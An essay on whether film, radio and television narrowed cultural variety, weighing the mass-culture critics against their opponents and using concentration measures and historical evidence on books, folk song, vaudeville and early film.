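# Mass culture and the homogenisation thesis: did radio, television and film narrow cultural variety?

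## The claim that mass media narrowed culture, and how variety is measured

The homogenisation thesis is the claim that mass media reduced the variety of culture. Mass media are technologies that deliver one identical work to a very large audience, chiefly film, records, radio and television. German émigré philosophers and American magazine critics gave the thesis its classic form between about 1940 and 1960, when a few Hollywood studios and broadcasting networks supplied much of what Americans watched and heard. Opponents replied that there had never been a single public with a single taste, and that the media gave most people more to choose from. Much of the disagreement depends on what each side means by variety.

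Complaints of this kind are older than broadcasting. The historian Gregory Claeys, in *Mass Culture and World Culture* (1986), traces them to the eighteenth century, when more Europeans learned to read and publishers brought out novels, newspapers and magazines for them. Critics objected that cheap imitations were corrupting popular taste. In the 1830s the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville argued on economic grounds that a large market draws creators towards mass production and away from small audiences. Thinkers of the Scottish Enlightenment had taught that a larger market brings more variety, as the economist Tyler Cowen explains in *Creative Destruction* (2002). Both effects are plausible, and film and radio enlarged the market for a single work far beyond anything Tocqueville knew.

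### The critics of mass culture

Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer wrote the best-known version of the thesis in American exile during the Second World War. In the opening lines of their chapter *The Culture Industry* (1944), they write that culture "now impresses the same stamp on everything". Their explanation begins with ownership. They argue that because the largest broadcaster depends on the electrical industry and the film studios depend on banks, the people in charge share the same interests and approve nothing that departs from their own rules or their idea of the customer. These people avoid untried kinds of work as too risky, and film producers distrust any manuscript not backed by a bestseller. Audiences who receive only proven formulas learn to expect them and then to ask for them, and the firms use this demand to justify what they produce.

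Adorno and Horkheimer blame cultural uniformity on the way a particular economy uses its machines. They expressly reject the technological explanation that a few production centres must supply identical goods to millions of consumers scattered over a continent. They argue that German theatres, orchestras and universities kept some independence for longer than their counterparts in more commercial countries because states and cities had shielded them from the market. If this is right, the same technology should produce different amounts of variety under different ownership or funding, which historians can check.

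Other parts of the argument are harder to check. Cinemas showed many kinds of film and newsstands sold many kinds of magazine, but Adorno and Horkheimer consider the differences illusory. They compare the difference between a Warner Brothers picture and a Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer picture to that between a Chrysler and a General Motors car. They argue that firms make expensive and cheap versions to sort consumers by income and sell something to each group. Even the director Orson Welles's breaks with Hollywood convention fit this scheme, because the industry treats them as "calculated mutations" that confirm the rules. If both conventional and unconventional films are evidence of uniformity, no film could count against the claim. The chapter argues by example and contains no counts. A fair test would need to establish how alike two films are before interpreting the likeness.

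Adorno had come closer to a testable claim three years earlier in *On Popular Music* (1941), written with the assistance of George Simpson. He says that the chorus of a popular song has thirty-two bars, its melody stays within an octave and one note, its subject belongs to a familiar type (the mother song, the nonsense song, the lament for a lost girl), and each section begins and ends on the expected harmonies. He argues that a theme in a Beethoven symphony takes its meaning from its position in the whole, whereas a listener could replace the opening of one hit's chorus with that of countless others and lose nothing.

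Adorno argues that this sameness began with imitation. Standard parts make cars cheaper, but he points out that composers still wrote songs by hand, one at a time, and that a song in an unusual form would have cost no more to write. In his account, hundreds of songs copy each success, and ordinary competition turns the most successful patterns into standards. The standards become "frozen" when a few large companies take control of the business, make them a condition of entry and refuse to promote anything else.

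Adorno calls the superficial differences that hide the songs' common pattern "pseudo-individualization": an odd chord, a jazz break that the harmony has fixed in advance, or the labels "swing" and "sweet" that help listeners tell Benny Goodman's band from Guy Lombardo's. "Plugging" is the relentless repetition of a song by publishers, bandleaders, radio stations and films. Adorno reasons that without plugging, listeners would not remember any one song, because the songs are so alike. The publisher therefore wants a song that is the same as every current hit except for one distinguishing feature.

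This account of the music business is much more precise than the later chapter. If concentrated control fixed the patterns of songs, songs should grow more alike as a few companies gain power and more varied when new companies enter the market. Adorno does not trace songs over time to show that this happened. His thirty-two-bar rule was also looser than some readers thought. Dwight Macdonald, an American essayist who admired the essay, reported that every popular song "without exception" had a chorus of the same length, but Adorno and Horkheimer acknowledged in 1944 that the public would forgive a hit for breaking the rule.

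Macdonald argues in *A Theory of Mass Culture* (1953) that democracy and popular schooling ended the upper classes' monopoly of culture, that businesses found a market in the newly educated masses, and that machines made books, pictures and music cheap enough to fill it. Many people now had to choose between a concert and a film, or between Tolstoy and a detective story. The easier work tends to win, and Macdonald calls this a Gresham's Law of culture, after the rule that bad money drives out good. Serious artists then lose their audience or move towards the popular product. When sound came to film, for instance, producers began to stage Broadway plays mainly to sell the film rights, and the experimental theatre of the 1920s all but disappeared. He thinks popular forms suffer too, because they start out fresh but managers and audience researchers turn the early successes into a formula.

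Macdonald took the word "homogenised" from dairy processing, where homogenising milk spreads the cream evenly through it. His main example was *Life*, a picture magazine read in both rich and poor households. A single issue might contain an explanation of atomic theory, an article on Rita Hayworth's love life, photographs of starving Korean children, nine colour pages of Renoir and a picture of a roller-skating horse. The contents were varied by any ordinary standard, but households that had once read different things now received the same mixture.

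Adorno and Horkheimer located the uniformity in the products themselves. They argued that firms divide the public by income and supply each group with its own products, which are alike beneath their surface differences. Figures on who reads what would bear on Macdonald's version but not on theirs. Macdonald also explained the uniformity differently, since he did not think private monopoly could be the whole cause. He believed the Soviet Union had even more mass culture than the United States, of a duller and more instructional kind. He compared the process to a reciprocating engine, in which the demand for trivial works and the supply of them drive each other, and he considered it useless to ask which came first.

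Macdonald's evidence for change over time was thin. He cites Leo Lowenthal's comparison of the biographical articles in two American magazines in 1901 and in 1940–41: the proportion about politicians, business people and professionals fell, while the proportion about entertainers rose by 50 per cent. Magazines can change their subjects in this way without covering fewer of them. Macdonald (1960) later conceded that most of the high culture of the past had also been mediocre and that posterity remembers only the best of it, "a few plums in a vast tasteless pudding". He maintained that mass culture was bad in a new way, because it lacked even the possibility of being good. That judgement is about quality, which can rise or fall without any change in variety.

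### Gans and the taste cultures

By then sociologists had begun to attack the picture of the public behind such theories. Macdonald had described the "mass man" as a solitary atom, identical with millions of others. Lang and Lang (2009), in *Mass Society, Mass Culture, and Mass Communication*, recount how Daniel Bell, Edward Shils and Raymond and Alice Bauer opposed this image in the 1950s and early 1960s. These critics could draw on studies of factories, slums, armies and elections, which had found that family, friends and workmates shaped how people behaved and how they received media messages. Lang and Lang add that the critics also had an ideological interest, since the Cold War made it attractive to show that American society was free and diverse. They also think the critics lumped together quite different theories of the mass. The findings on personal ties still stand, but they concern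 how people receive a programme and do not establish how many different programmes were available.

The American sociologist Herbert Gans made the fullest reply on culture itself in *Popular Culture and High Culture* (1974), which describes a society of several "taste cultures", each with its own public and standards. *Herbert J. Gans* (2022), a summary on the teaching site ReviseSociology, lists high, upper-middle, lower-middle, low and "quasi-folk low" culture, along with cultures based on age and ethnicity. The public for high culture wants works that examine social and philosophical questions and cares less about plot and entertainment. Gans held that all these cultures had equal worth and that people had a right to the one they preferred.

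Gans's list of taste cultures makes a claim of fact as well as value. Taste cultures depend mainly on class, as Claeys notes, although many people belong to more than one. If Gans could still tell several apart in 1974, after two decades of national television, high and popular culture had not merged as thoroughly as Macdonald feared. In a revised edition twenty-five years later, Gans conceded that the two had moved somewhat closer together. He still found that graduates of elite universities and people who had stopped at high school made very different choices, visited different cinemas and museums, and watched different television channels.

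Gans's scheme of five taste cultures is a strong answer to Macdonald. It is a weaker answer to Adorno and Horkheimer, who had already granted that the industry makes different products for different classes but denied that the products differ in any important way. The scheme also leaves out geography. Every city in the United States could contain the same five taste cultures, which would make the country divided by class but uniform from coast to coast.

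### Three claims in one

Writers on both sides thus used a single name for several different things. Concentration is the degree to which a few works, performers or firms take most of the audience or income. Similarity of works is how alike works are in form and content, however the audience is divided among them. Between-place variety is how much culture differs from one place to another. People who say that the media narrowed culture may mean that concentration rose, that works grew more alike or that places did, and any one of these can happen without the others.

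Concentration of attention, similarity among works and differences between places can vary independently. If a whole country listened to only ten songs, including a hymn, a blues, a waltz and a comic monologue, concentration would be extreme but the works would be very different. If it divided its attention equally among a thousand thirty-two-bar laments for a lost girl, there would be almost no concentration, yet Adorno's complaint that popular songs are all alike would be entirely justified. If each village sang only one song, unique to that village, concentration within each village would be total even though no two villages were alike. If every village spread its listening evenly across the same thousand songs, there would be hardly any concentration and no difference between villages.

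The distinction matters because later writers drew on theories about different things. The economist Sherwin Rosen's theory of superstars explains why audiences concentrate on a few performers, whereas the folklorist Alan Lomax's warning of a cultural "grey-out" was about places becoming more alike, so evidence for one does not support the other.

### Measuring concentration and similarity

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of the total audience held by the few most popular works, such as the top four songs, which anyone can calculate from a sales chart. Its drawback is that very different markets can have the same result. In one market, four songs might each have 20 per cent of the listening. In another, one song might have 65 per cent and the next three 5 per cent each. The top four have 80 per cent in both markets, and twenty minor songs share the rest equally, but a single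 song dominates only the second market.

The Herfindahl index, which economists also use to judge competition between firms, takes account of every share. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for the share of each work, as fractions that add up to 1. The index is the sum of their squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. H is the chance that two listens picked at random are of the same song. It equals 1 when one song has the entire audience and 1/n when n songs are equally popular.

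Most people find an index of 0.16 hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it to an effective number, 1/H, which is the number of equally popular works that would produce the same concentration. Five equally popular songs have an index of 5 × 0.2², or 0.2, and an effective number of 5. If one of the five takes 60 per cent of the listening and the others take 10 per cent each, the index rises to 0.4 and the effective number drops to 2.5, even though there are still five songs. The two markets with the same top-four share have effective numbers of about 6.2 and 2.3.

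Any measure of cultural variety depends on what one counts and over what period. Concentration among record companies can rise while concentration among songs falls, because one company may sell many different songs. A weekly Top 10 may contain only ten titles over a year, or 520 if every song changes every week. The sociologist Kieran Healy (2003), writing in *Markets and Cultural Diversity* without the exact figures to hand, recalled that some fifteen years earlier about 75 per cent more new songs had entered the American Top 10 in a year. Such a fall in turnover would reduce variety over the year, but counting the songs in each week's chart would not reveal it.

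None of these measures takes any account of content. Twenty copies of one formula count as twenty works. To measure similarity, researchers have to describe each work by a set of features, such as tempo, chords, length or subject, and calculate a distance between every pair of works. The average distance is then a measure of how varied the works are. Weighting each pair by the popularity of the two works combines both ideas:

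D = the sum, over all pairs i and j, of sᵢ × sⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between works i and j, and D is the expected distance between the works heard in two randomly chosen listenings. If every two different works count as exactly one unit apart, D equals 1 − H, so the measure of concentration is the special case that ignores how the works differ.

The weak point in measuring musical variety is the choice of features, because a finding that songs have grown more alike applies only to the features measured. Adorno observed that hits such as "Deep Purple" have wider melodic leaps than most tunes by Haydn, and that the songwriters of Tin Pan Alley, New York's popular song trade, used more kinds of chord than the Viennese classics. A researcher who measured leaps and chords would therefore find popular music richer. But Adorno objected to the way the parts of a popular song fit into a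 ready-made frame, which is much harder to measure.

### Ten towns and a radio network

Geography also complicates the measurement of variety. For example, ten towns of equal size might each have five songs of their own, all equally popular and none known in any other town. A radio network then starts sending all ten towns the same twenty songs, the old songs die out, and people listen to the twenty equally.

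| | Before radio | After radio |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of songs in each town | 5 | 20 |
| Effective number of songs in the country | 50 | 20 |
| Share of the top four songs in each town | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the top four songs in the country | 8% | 20% |

Within-place variety, the number of different works available to a person in one place, has risen from 5 songs to 20, while variety across the whole country has fallen from 50 to 20. A historian with national figures would correctly report that music had become more concentrated and less varied, and a resident of any of the towns would correctly remember that radio greatly widened their choice. Dividing the country's effective number by the town's gives a measure of between-place variety. Before radio it is 50 ÷ 5, or 10, as expected for ten towns with no songs in common. Afterwards it is 20 ÷ 20, or 1, because every town has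 the same songs.

The gain to the townspeople depends on how evenly they listen. If one of the twenty songs takes half of all the listening and the other nineteen share the rest equally, within-place variety in the sense of choice remains at 20, because all twenty are still on offer. But the effective number of songs that people hear is 3.8, fewer than the five they had before.

Local songs can also survive alongside the network's. If each town keeps its five old songs for a fifth of its listening and gives the rest to the network's twenty, the number of titles in the country rises from 50 to 70. The effective number nationally still falls, to about 30, because each local song has a very small share of the national audience. Within each town, the effective number rises to 25. A count of titles and a measure of concentration can thus move in opposite directions even when both are correct.

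Cowen brought the distinction between diversity within societies and diversity across them into the debate over trade in culture. When one society sells a new artwork to another, he wrote, diversity within the buying society rises and diversity across the two societies falls. Healy traces the idea back to the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued that the division of labour makes the members of a society less alike but makes societies more alike, because every society divides its labour in much the same way.

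Cowen prefers the first kind of diversity because he cares about the range of lives and works open to each person. He objects that comparing one country with another treats people as members of a collective. He also distinguishes the diversity that exists in the world from the diversity that people can enjoy. He argues that the world of 1450 was extremely varied, but hardly anyone could benefit from that variety. In the example, fifty songs existed before radio, but only a traveller who visited all ten towns could have heard them all.

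In *The Fate of Culture*, a shorter version of his argument, Cowen concedes that global trade will destroy some "precious and irreplaceable small cultures". Their distinctive character depends on the absence of outside alternatives, so the wider choice that benefits their members also causes the loss. In Tahiti, for example, people neglected the making of fine bark cloth once Western goods had more prestige. Cultural separation may also be a source of new works. Healy points out that people with wide-ranging tastes have reason to hope that others do not share them, since a world of such people might stop producing the distinctive local things they enjoy.

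A reviewer on the weblog Three-Toed Sloth, in *Rootless Cosmopolites of the World, Unite!* (2003), was only half convinced by Cowen's book, because it never defined diversity and because variety within a culture might not be comparable with variety across cultures. Effective numbers provide a definition, at least for a case as simple as the ten towns, where both kinds of variety can be measured by counting songs. But people who agree on every number may still disagree about how many lost local songs a wider choice in each town is worth, because that is a value judgement.

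The numbers in the "before" column are also invented. Historians who want to apply the scheme to real towns need to know what people sang, read and watched before the media arrived, and the critics of mass culture mostly assumed that this past was rich. According to Lang and Lang, the Bauers left open whether media entertainment had lowered taste, because they doubted that anyone could find reliable enough data on earlier periods. Whether radio narrowed or widened variety in the example depends on what came before it. If the ten towns had all been singing the same five songs from the same printed sheets, radio would have raised the country's variety from 5 songs to 20.

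## What people read, sang and watched before film and broadcasting

In the invented example of the ten towns, each town had five songs that nobody sang anywhere else. Many complaints about mass media assume a similar past, in which places differed greatly but each offered little choice. Historians can check both parts of that assumption for the century before broadcasting. The most useful evidence concerns British books, French speech and American popular song, and the answer differs for each.

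### What a book cost

William St Clair's *The Reading Nation in the Romantic Period* (2004) examines which books British people could get hold of, and when, mainly from the 1790s to the 1830s. St Clair collected prices, print runs and sales from more than fifty surviving archives of printers, publishers and booksellers, most of which scholars had seldom used. Literary historians had usually concentrated on the authors whom later generations admired. But William Wordsworth, after whom they sometimes name the age, published most of his books in editions of 500 to 1,000 copies, in a country of more than ten million people.

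New books were luxuries. St Clair's 2005 lecture *The Political Economy of Reading* takes a retired senior naval captain's 100 shillings a week as a typical gentleman's income. Walter Scott's narrative poem *The Lady of the Lake* first came out in a large format at 42 shillings, more than two-fifths of that weekly income. *Reading Habits*, Timothy Larsen's review of St Clair's work, notes that a maid would have had to spend six weeks' income on a typical new book. Wordsworth's long poem *The Excursion* (1814) also cost 42 shillings, according to another review, in the London Review of Books. The publisher printed 500 copies, sold 400 in six years and still had 36 in stock twenty years later.

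St Clair attributes these prices to the publisher's monopoly. A firm with the sole right to copy a text earns most by selling first to the people who will pay most, and then lowering the price in steps. Scott's publisher took fifteen years to bring *The Lady of the Lake* down to 12 and then 9 shillings, while sales rose from about a thousand copies to tens of thousands. The price fell no further until the copyright ran out in the 1840s. By contrast, the courts refused to protect Lord Byron's *Don Juan* because they thought it harmful. Pirate publishers crammed the poem into tiny books, and the price fell from 57 shillings to 5 within two years of its first complete edition. Sales reached several hundred thousand, and clerks and artisans could at last afford a modern poem.

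Byron was famous and *Don Juan* was scandalous, so price cannot explain the whole difference between the two poems. Comparing works by a single author gives better evidence. Robert Southey had written a radical play, *Wat Tyler*, in his youth, and was horrified when a publisher printed it in 1817. He sued, but the lord chancellor denied him an injunction because he considered the play harmful, and pirates sold it cheaply. St Clair estimates that it sold two or three times as many copies as all Southey's other works combined. Scandal must have helped *Wat Tyler* too, though Southey's respectable books had every advantage except a low price.

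### The 1774 ruling and the old canon

Before 1774 English publishers treated copyright as permanent. An Act of 1710 had limited it to 14 years for new books and 21 for books already in print, but the English courts kept granting injunctions against anyone who reprinted an older title. Scottish judges enforced the Act's time limits, so an Edinburgh publisher, Alexander Donaldson, reprinted old English books and opened a shop in London that sold them for about half the usual price. The London firms sued, and in 1774 the House of Lords, the highest court for both countries, ruled that perpetual copyright was unlawful.

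The change in the law had a large and quick effect on old books. According to St Clair, Defoe's *Robinson Crusoe* sold more copies in about five years than in all the decades since 1719. More copies of Shakespeare sold in the next twenty-five years than in the century and a half since the first collected edition. Publishers also began to issue abridgements and anthologies, which copyright owners had suppressed since about 1600 to protect the price of the full texts. Printers still made these books by hand, with methods that had changed little since Gutenberg. The law had altered what people could read without any change in the machinery, as one would expect from Adorno and Horkheimer's argument about ownership.

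Historians dispute how much of the change the ruling caused. Richard Sher argues in *The Enlightenment and the Book* (2006) that St Clair applies the theory of monopoly too rigidly and overstates the importance of 1774. The timing supports St Clair. Book output grew only slightly in the first three-quarters of the eighteenth century, even though population and real incomes rose, and then climbed fast in the last quarter. But demand from new readers may also have been rising, and a single turning point is not enough to separate the two causes. The sales of individual old titles are better evidence, because it is hard to see why readers in the late 1770s would suddenly have wanted a book from 1719 unless it had become cheap.

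The ruling did much less for new books. Parliament lengthened copyright to 28 years in 1808 and to 42 years or the author's lifetime in 1842, so publishers could go on selling recent work at high prices. The cheap market consisted mainly of what St Clair calls the "old canon", authors whose copyright had expired between the ruling and these extensions. A reader in 1792 could buy a selection of eighteenth-century verse in parts at sixpence each, and the publisher Cooke issued whole series of cheap reprints. Middle-class readers who relied on such editions were reading about the England of their grandparents. Poorer people had long made do with the Bible, almanacs, ballads and chapbooks, which were small booklets sold door to door by pedlars. Many chapbooks retold medieval romances such as *Guy of Warwick* and *Bevis of Hampton*, in versions several hundred years old.

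Most British households in 1800 had little choice of reading. London firms dominated the English trade, and pedlars carried the same titles across the country, so a labourer in Devon probably had much the same books as one in Northumberland. Reading differed sharply between income groups. St Clair describes layers of readers whose books became older as their incomes fell, with modern medicine at the top and folklore at the bottom. Like Gans's taste cultures, these layers divided people by class rather than by place.

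Audiences were also highly concentrated long before film. Few of the many pamphlets debating the French Revolution sold more than 500 or 750 copies, but publishers produced over twenty thousand copies of Edmund Burke's attack on it in the early 1790s. Scott's romances in verse and prose had sold more than two million copies in Britain by the middle of the nineteenth century, which St Clair thinks may have been a million more than all other authors combined. He must mean authors of new literature, since the Bible alone sold on a vast scale. If the estimate is roughly right, Scott had about two-thirds of the market. His share alone would then give a Herfindahl index of at least 0.44 and an effective number of authors of at most 2.25, however many others were in print. Concentration by title would be far lower, because Scott wrote so many books.

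This concentration arose even though the technology of printing favoured variety. In Britain and across Europe, print runs stayed between about 500 and 3,000 copies from the sixteenth century to the early nineteenth. Once a printer had run off some 3,000 copies, it paid better to reuse the type for a new page than to keep the old page standing in the hope of more sales. St Clair concludes that movable type encouraged publishers to bring out new texts, whereas other ways of copying encourage more copies of existing ones. In the nineteenth century printers began to work from stereotype plates, solid metal casts of a whole page, and by the middle of the century some runs had become much longer. Film and radio favoured the wider distribution of existing works even more strongly, since one more cinema needed only another print of the film and one more listener cost the station nothing.

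The number of copies is also an imperfect measure of readership, because families read aloud, pamphlets passed from hand to hand, and book clubs and lending libraries spread the cost of a volume over many people. Larsen, drawing on Jonathan Rose's history of working-class readers, describes how manual workers built up book collections when the state did not provide them. Most state schools still had no library in 1900, but Welsh coalminers paid for their own libraries, and the one at Tredegar grew to 100,000 volumes. By the end of the nineteenth century, virtually everyone in Britain regularly read books, magazines or newspapers. Cheap print and shared purchase had therefore enormously widened the range of reading available to a household over a hundred years.

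### Languages and ballads

Language is the strongest evidence that places once differed. The historian Eugen Weber argued in *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976) that much of rural France was hardly French until late in the nineteenth century. He relied on an official survey of 1863, according to which people in 8,381 of 37,510 communes spoke no French. These communes held about a quarter of the population. Their inhabitants spoke Breton, Basque, Flemish, German dialects, Catalan, Corsican or a form of Occitan, the language family of the south. Songs and stories in these languages could spread only where people understood them.

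Weber's figures need careful handling. He wrote that French was a foreign language to almost half the children who would reach adulthood in the last quarter of the century, but in the survey only about 450,000 of some four million schoolchildren, or 11 per cent, spoke no French at all. Weber reached almost half by adding nearly 1.5 million who could speak or understand French but could not write it, which would also have been true of many Parisians. The survey also classed whole communes as French-speaking or not, although many people used one language at market and another at home. Officials, however, had a motive to exaggerate progress, which would bias the count towards French speakers.

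Other historians objected to the larger picture. Weber took many of his examples from the poorer west, centre and south, which were not typical of the country. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Did the Cake of Custom Break?* (1979) that villagers had for generations worked for distant markets and left home to find jobs, so the isolated peasant was largely a myth. This weakens the claim that villages were closed worlds, but even on a cautious reading of the survey, millions of French citizens in the 1860s lived in places where the everyday language was not French.

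How much songs differed from place to place is harder to judge, because it depends on what counts as the same song. Francis James Child, a Harvard professor, published 305 English and Scottish ballads between 1882 and 1898, many of them in a dozen or more versions. The English collector Cecil Sharp went to the southern Appalachian mountains during the First World War to look for songs that settlers had brought from Britain. The enlarged edition of his collection, published in 1932, contains 274 songs and ballads with 968 tunes, so counting tunes instead of titles gives a total more than three times as high.

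Counting songs by title and counting them by tune and wording are both reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions about geography. Appalachia and England shared many titles, including "Barbara Allen", while singers in neighbouring valleys might use different tunes and words for the same song. Measuring how much versions differ works better than either count, because oral singing produced many small differences between songs with the same story. Recordings would later let everyone hear the same version, and the resulting loss of variety does not show up in a list of titles.

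Amateur music was not always local either. Larsen reports from Rose's study that ironworkers sang opera choruses together at work, that Welsh strikers declaimed words from Handel, and that one family named its children Handel, Haydn, Elgar, Verdi and Rossini. These people made their own music instead of buying it ready-made, and critics of mass culture are right that such habits mattered. But the choruses came from an international repertoire, so much of the music would have been the same from one industrial town to the next, even though the singers were different.

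### Schools, railways and armies

Weber dated the decisive change in the French countryside to the years between 1870 and 1914. Branch railways and better roads took farm produce out of remote districts and brought factory goods and newspapers in. Laws of 1881 and 1882 made primary education free and compulsory. Lessons were in French, and some teachers punished children for speaking the local language in the playground. Military service put young men from all regions in barracks where French was the only language they shared. They had reasons to keep using it after they went home, since French let them deal with officials, look for work in a city and read the papers.

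Each of these institutions made places more alike while giving the people in them more to choose from. When Breton children learned French, they gained access to a national literature, and their districts became less distinct from others. The same happened in Wales, where the census showed that the proportion of people who spoke Welsh fell from just under half in 1901 to 43.5 per cent in 1911, more than a decade before the first British broadcasts. Migration from England into the coalfields and schooling in English each account for part of the fall.

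Railways did much to connect the rural American South to the national market before radio. *Messin' with the Furniture Man* (Mancini, 2004) gathers evidence that even the region's supposedly isolated hills were part of that market well before broadcasting began. The rail network grew rapidly between the 1870s and the 1890s. Mail-order firms such as Montgomery Ward and Sears, Roebuck sent out catalogues, the post office began delivering to farms in 1896, and parcel post followed in 1913. By the 1920s cheap guitars were common in the South. In the first decade of the century, the father and brother of the Kentucky singer Jean Ritchie walked eighty miles home from a freight office with a phonograph.

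Mancini stresses that people sought out the market as well as receiving it. Hundreds of thousands left Appalachian farms for mines and mill towns between 1880 and 1930, and many kept ties with home or came back. Returning miners could bring home songs as well as wages. This migration mixed musical traditions within each district while linking it to others.

### Entertainment from an office in New York

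Commercial entertainment was a centralised national business before it could be delivered electronically. Tin Pan Alley, the songwriting trade in Manhattan, sold its songs as sheet music. *The Best Songs Came from the Gutters* (2023) describes how its leading firms sold millions of copies of a single hit across the country. These firms constantly replaced their hits with new ones. Sheet music standardised the repertoire more than the sound, because buyers received the same notes and words but performed the songs themselves, on a piano or guitar at home, and could change the speed or leave out a verse.

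A song publisher could rarely make a national hit without first making a local one, so firms tried out their songs in saloons, dance halls and theatres throughout Manhattan, among many different social and ethnic groups. *The Best Songs Came from the Gutters* argues that these places and audiences shaped what the firms produced. Adorno's account of the song trade gives such audiences little role. Customers in Ohio or Georgia had no such influence, and the tastes of immigrant New York reached them as the latest national fashion.

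In the mid-nineteenth century, many American towns had a resident theatre company, which put on a different play every few nights with the same actors. Railways made it practical to send a complete production on tour, with its own cast and scenery, and by the end of the century most resident companies had gone. Townspeople now saw more actors and more polished productions, but New York managers chose these productions and sent the same ones to other towns. In 1896 a group of theatre owners formed the Theatrical Syndicate, which planned tours centrally and so had great power over which plays reached which towns.

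Booking was most centralised in vaudeville. A vaudeville show was a bill of short, unrelated acts, such as singing, comedy, acrobatics or magic. In the early twentieth century, vaudeville was the most popular kind of theatre in the United States. Benjamin Keith and Edward Albee, who had built a chain of theatres, controlled the main eastern and western circuits by 1900, according to a reference article from EBSCO, and in 1906 they set up the United Booking Office. *The Informational Economy of Vaudeville and the Business of American Entertainment* (Backer, 2021) describes booking offices that moved tens of thousands of performers across hundreds of stages and gathered information about how each act was received. A trade directory in *The Billboard* (1916) lists the head offices of the "Ohio Circuit" and the "Southern Theater Circuit" on Broadway.

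Performers often paid a tenth or more of their salaries for access to this booking system. A lawyer for the Federal Trade Commission, which investigated the business in 1919, said that "the employee employs the employer to get the employer to employ the employee". Local managers had more freedom. One told the commission that nobody was in absolute charge of booking, since each manager could reject any act. Managers of Keith's theatres also wrote reports on the acts they saw. The offices could therefore choose acts to suit local taste, but only from a common pool of performers.

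Vaudeville gave a medium-sized town far more variety than it could have produced on its own, but it also made the towns on a circuit more alike, because the same acts passed through them in turn. A live act could play in only one place at a time, so a national audience required a very large number of performers. Film removed that limit and eliminated much of the work of live entertainers. *Far from Hollywood*, a paper on regional theatre managers, argues that film executives adopted the structures and monopolistic tactics of the vaudeville booking agencies.

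### The songs of Dick Justice

Such entertainment had reached even places that later listeners thought of as untouched. Dick Justice, a coal miner from Logan County, West Virginia, travelled to Chicago in May 1929 to make a few records for the Brunswick company, and never recorded again. One of them was "Henry Lee", a version of a murder ballad in Child's collection. In 1952 the collector Harry Smith chose it to open his *Anthology of American Folk Music*, which folk revivalists came to revere. To many of the anthology's admirers, Justice's voice seemed to come from an old and isolated America.

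Justice learned some songs from older musicians, who had learned them from musicians older still. According to Mancini, he learned others from phonograph records, vaudeville and minstrel shows, sheet music and the radio. At the same sessions he recorded "Cocaine", his reworking of an 1890s minstrel song about a furniture dealer who takes back goods bought on credit. Black and white musicians had performed versions of that song for three decades. Frank Hutchison, a neighbour in Logan County, recorded songs about the *Titanic* and the road to Tipperary.

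Justice recorded in 1929, after broadcasting had begun, so his repertoire alone cannot establish what people sang before it. Songs with known dates are better evidence. In 1923 the Georgia fiddler John Carson recorded "Little Old Cabin in the Lane", often called the first country record. It sounded thoroughly rural, and the company sold it as rural music, but the professional songwriter William Shakespeare Hays had written it in 1871. Hays's song sheets sold in the hundreds of thousands after the Civil War, and minstrel troupes had performed this song for decades before Carson recorded it. The song had gone from printed hit to traditional music within the lifetime of its first buyers.

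Justice's music was still distinct from New York's. He changed the furniture song considerably, and the versions by the Black singer Lil McClintock and the white minstrel Emmett Miller differ from his in words and manner. Musicians made distinct works from the same commercial material because each had to perform it afresh. The common source reduced the number of separate songs in the country, but local performers kept creating new versions of the songs they shared. Something similar had probably happened to ballads in earlier centuries, when street sellers sold them on printed sheets and singers altered them from memory.

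### What collectors kept

Mancini's most troubling point for any measurement of the past is that the people who preserved it were selective. Child and Smith both passed over songs of the furniture-man type because they were looking for a tradition older than the market. Justice's "Henry Lee" has been in circulation since 1952, while his "Cocaine" disappeared until a reissue in the 1970s. A scholar who studied only Smith's famous collection would conclude that Justice sang ancient ballads. Sharp had gone to the Appalachians with the same interest and was not looking for last year's vaudeville hits. Such collections make rural places look more distinct from cities than they were.

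Collections can also understate local variety. Collectors who wanted old ballads had little interest in a comic verse about a neighbour or last winter's flood, which might have been the most purely local song in the village. Nobody wrote down most such verses, so they cannot be recovered. Collections are therefore evidence that distant singers shared certain songs, but they don't record how much of anyone's singing those songs made up, and an effective number cannot be calculated without those shares.

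The record of printed matter has gaps too. Cheap booklets fell apart or ended up as waste paper. Larsen mentions that pedlars asked for religious tracts on soft paper, evidently because they knew buyers would use them as toilet paper. The only surviving reports by vaudeville managers are from Keith's theatres. Publishers' ledgers are much sounder evidence, and St Clair's figures for prices and print runs are about as good as a historian of the period can hope for. But a ledger records only how many copies left the warehouse, not who finished the book or what they made of it.

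Research has narrowed some of these gaps. In *The English Common Reader* (1957), the first large history of Britain's mass reading public, Richard Altick declined to describe ordinary readers' tastes, mainly because scholars then knew of few documents that could reveal them. Historians have since found working people's memoirs and diaries, library borrowing registers and notes in the margins of books. St Clair values these sources but warns that they are a tiny and perhaps unrepresentative remnant, since almost all reading left no written trace. Readers who recorded their responses, such as a miner who wrote of his delight in Homer, were unusual in doing so.

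The choice of starting date matters as much as the quality of the records. The assumption that places differed from one another and that each offered little choice fits the speech of a Breton village in 1860 fairly well. It fits the cheap reading of an English village in 1800 badly, because neighbouring villages had the same few chapbooks, and it fits an Ohio town on a vaudeville circuit in 1910 even less well. Anyone who compares the radio age with 1860 will attribute to radio the changes made by schools, railways, armies and mail-order catalogues. A fair test has to start from about 1910, when many places had already grown more alike and their inhabitants had far more to read, sing and watch than their grandparents had.

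## Film and the decline of live entertainment, 1900 to 1938

At nineteen, Charlie Chaplin once played three London music halls in a single night, with a private bus to rush his company between them. Few live performers could have fitted in more. About five years later he was making films, and thousands of cinemas around the world could show him on the same evening. The economic historian Gerben Bakker (2009) uses this example in *Time and Productivity Growth in Services* to introduce a change in how entertainment reached its audience. By 1900 vaudeville's booking offices were already moving performers between venues about as efficiently as the railways allowed, so live entertainment could hardly reach more people with the same number of performers.

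Film automated the performance. Actors played a scene once, and a projector repeated it as often as anyone would pay to see it. Film also standardised what audiences saw. A town at the end of a touring circuit might get understudies and second-rate scenery, but a film brought it the same cast and sets as New York. Different films could still vary as much as different plays. Film also made the performance tradable. A theatre manager could send actors and costumes by rail, but the actors still had to perform in front of each audience. A film company could sell or rent out the recorded performance.

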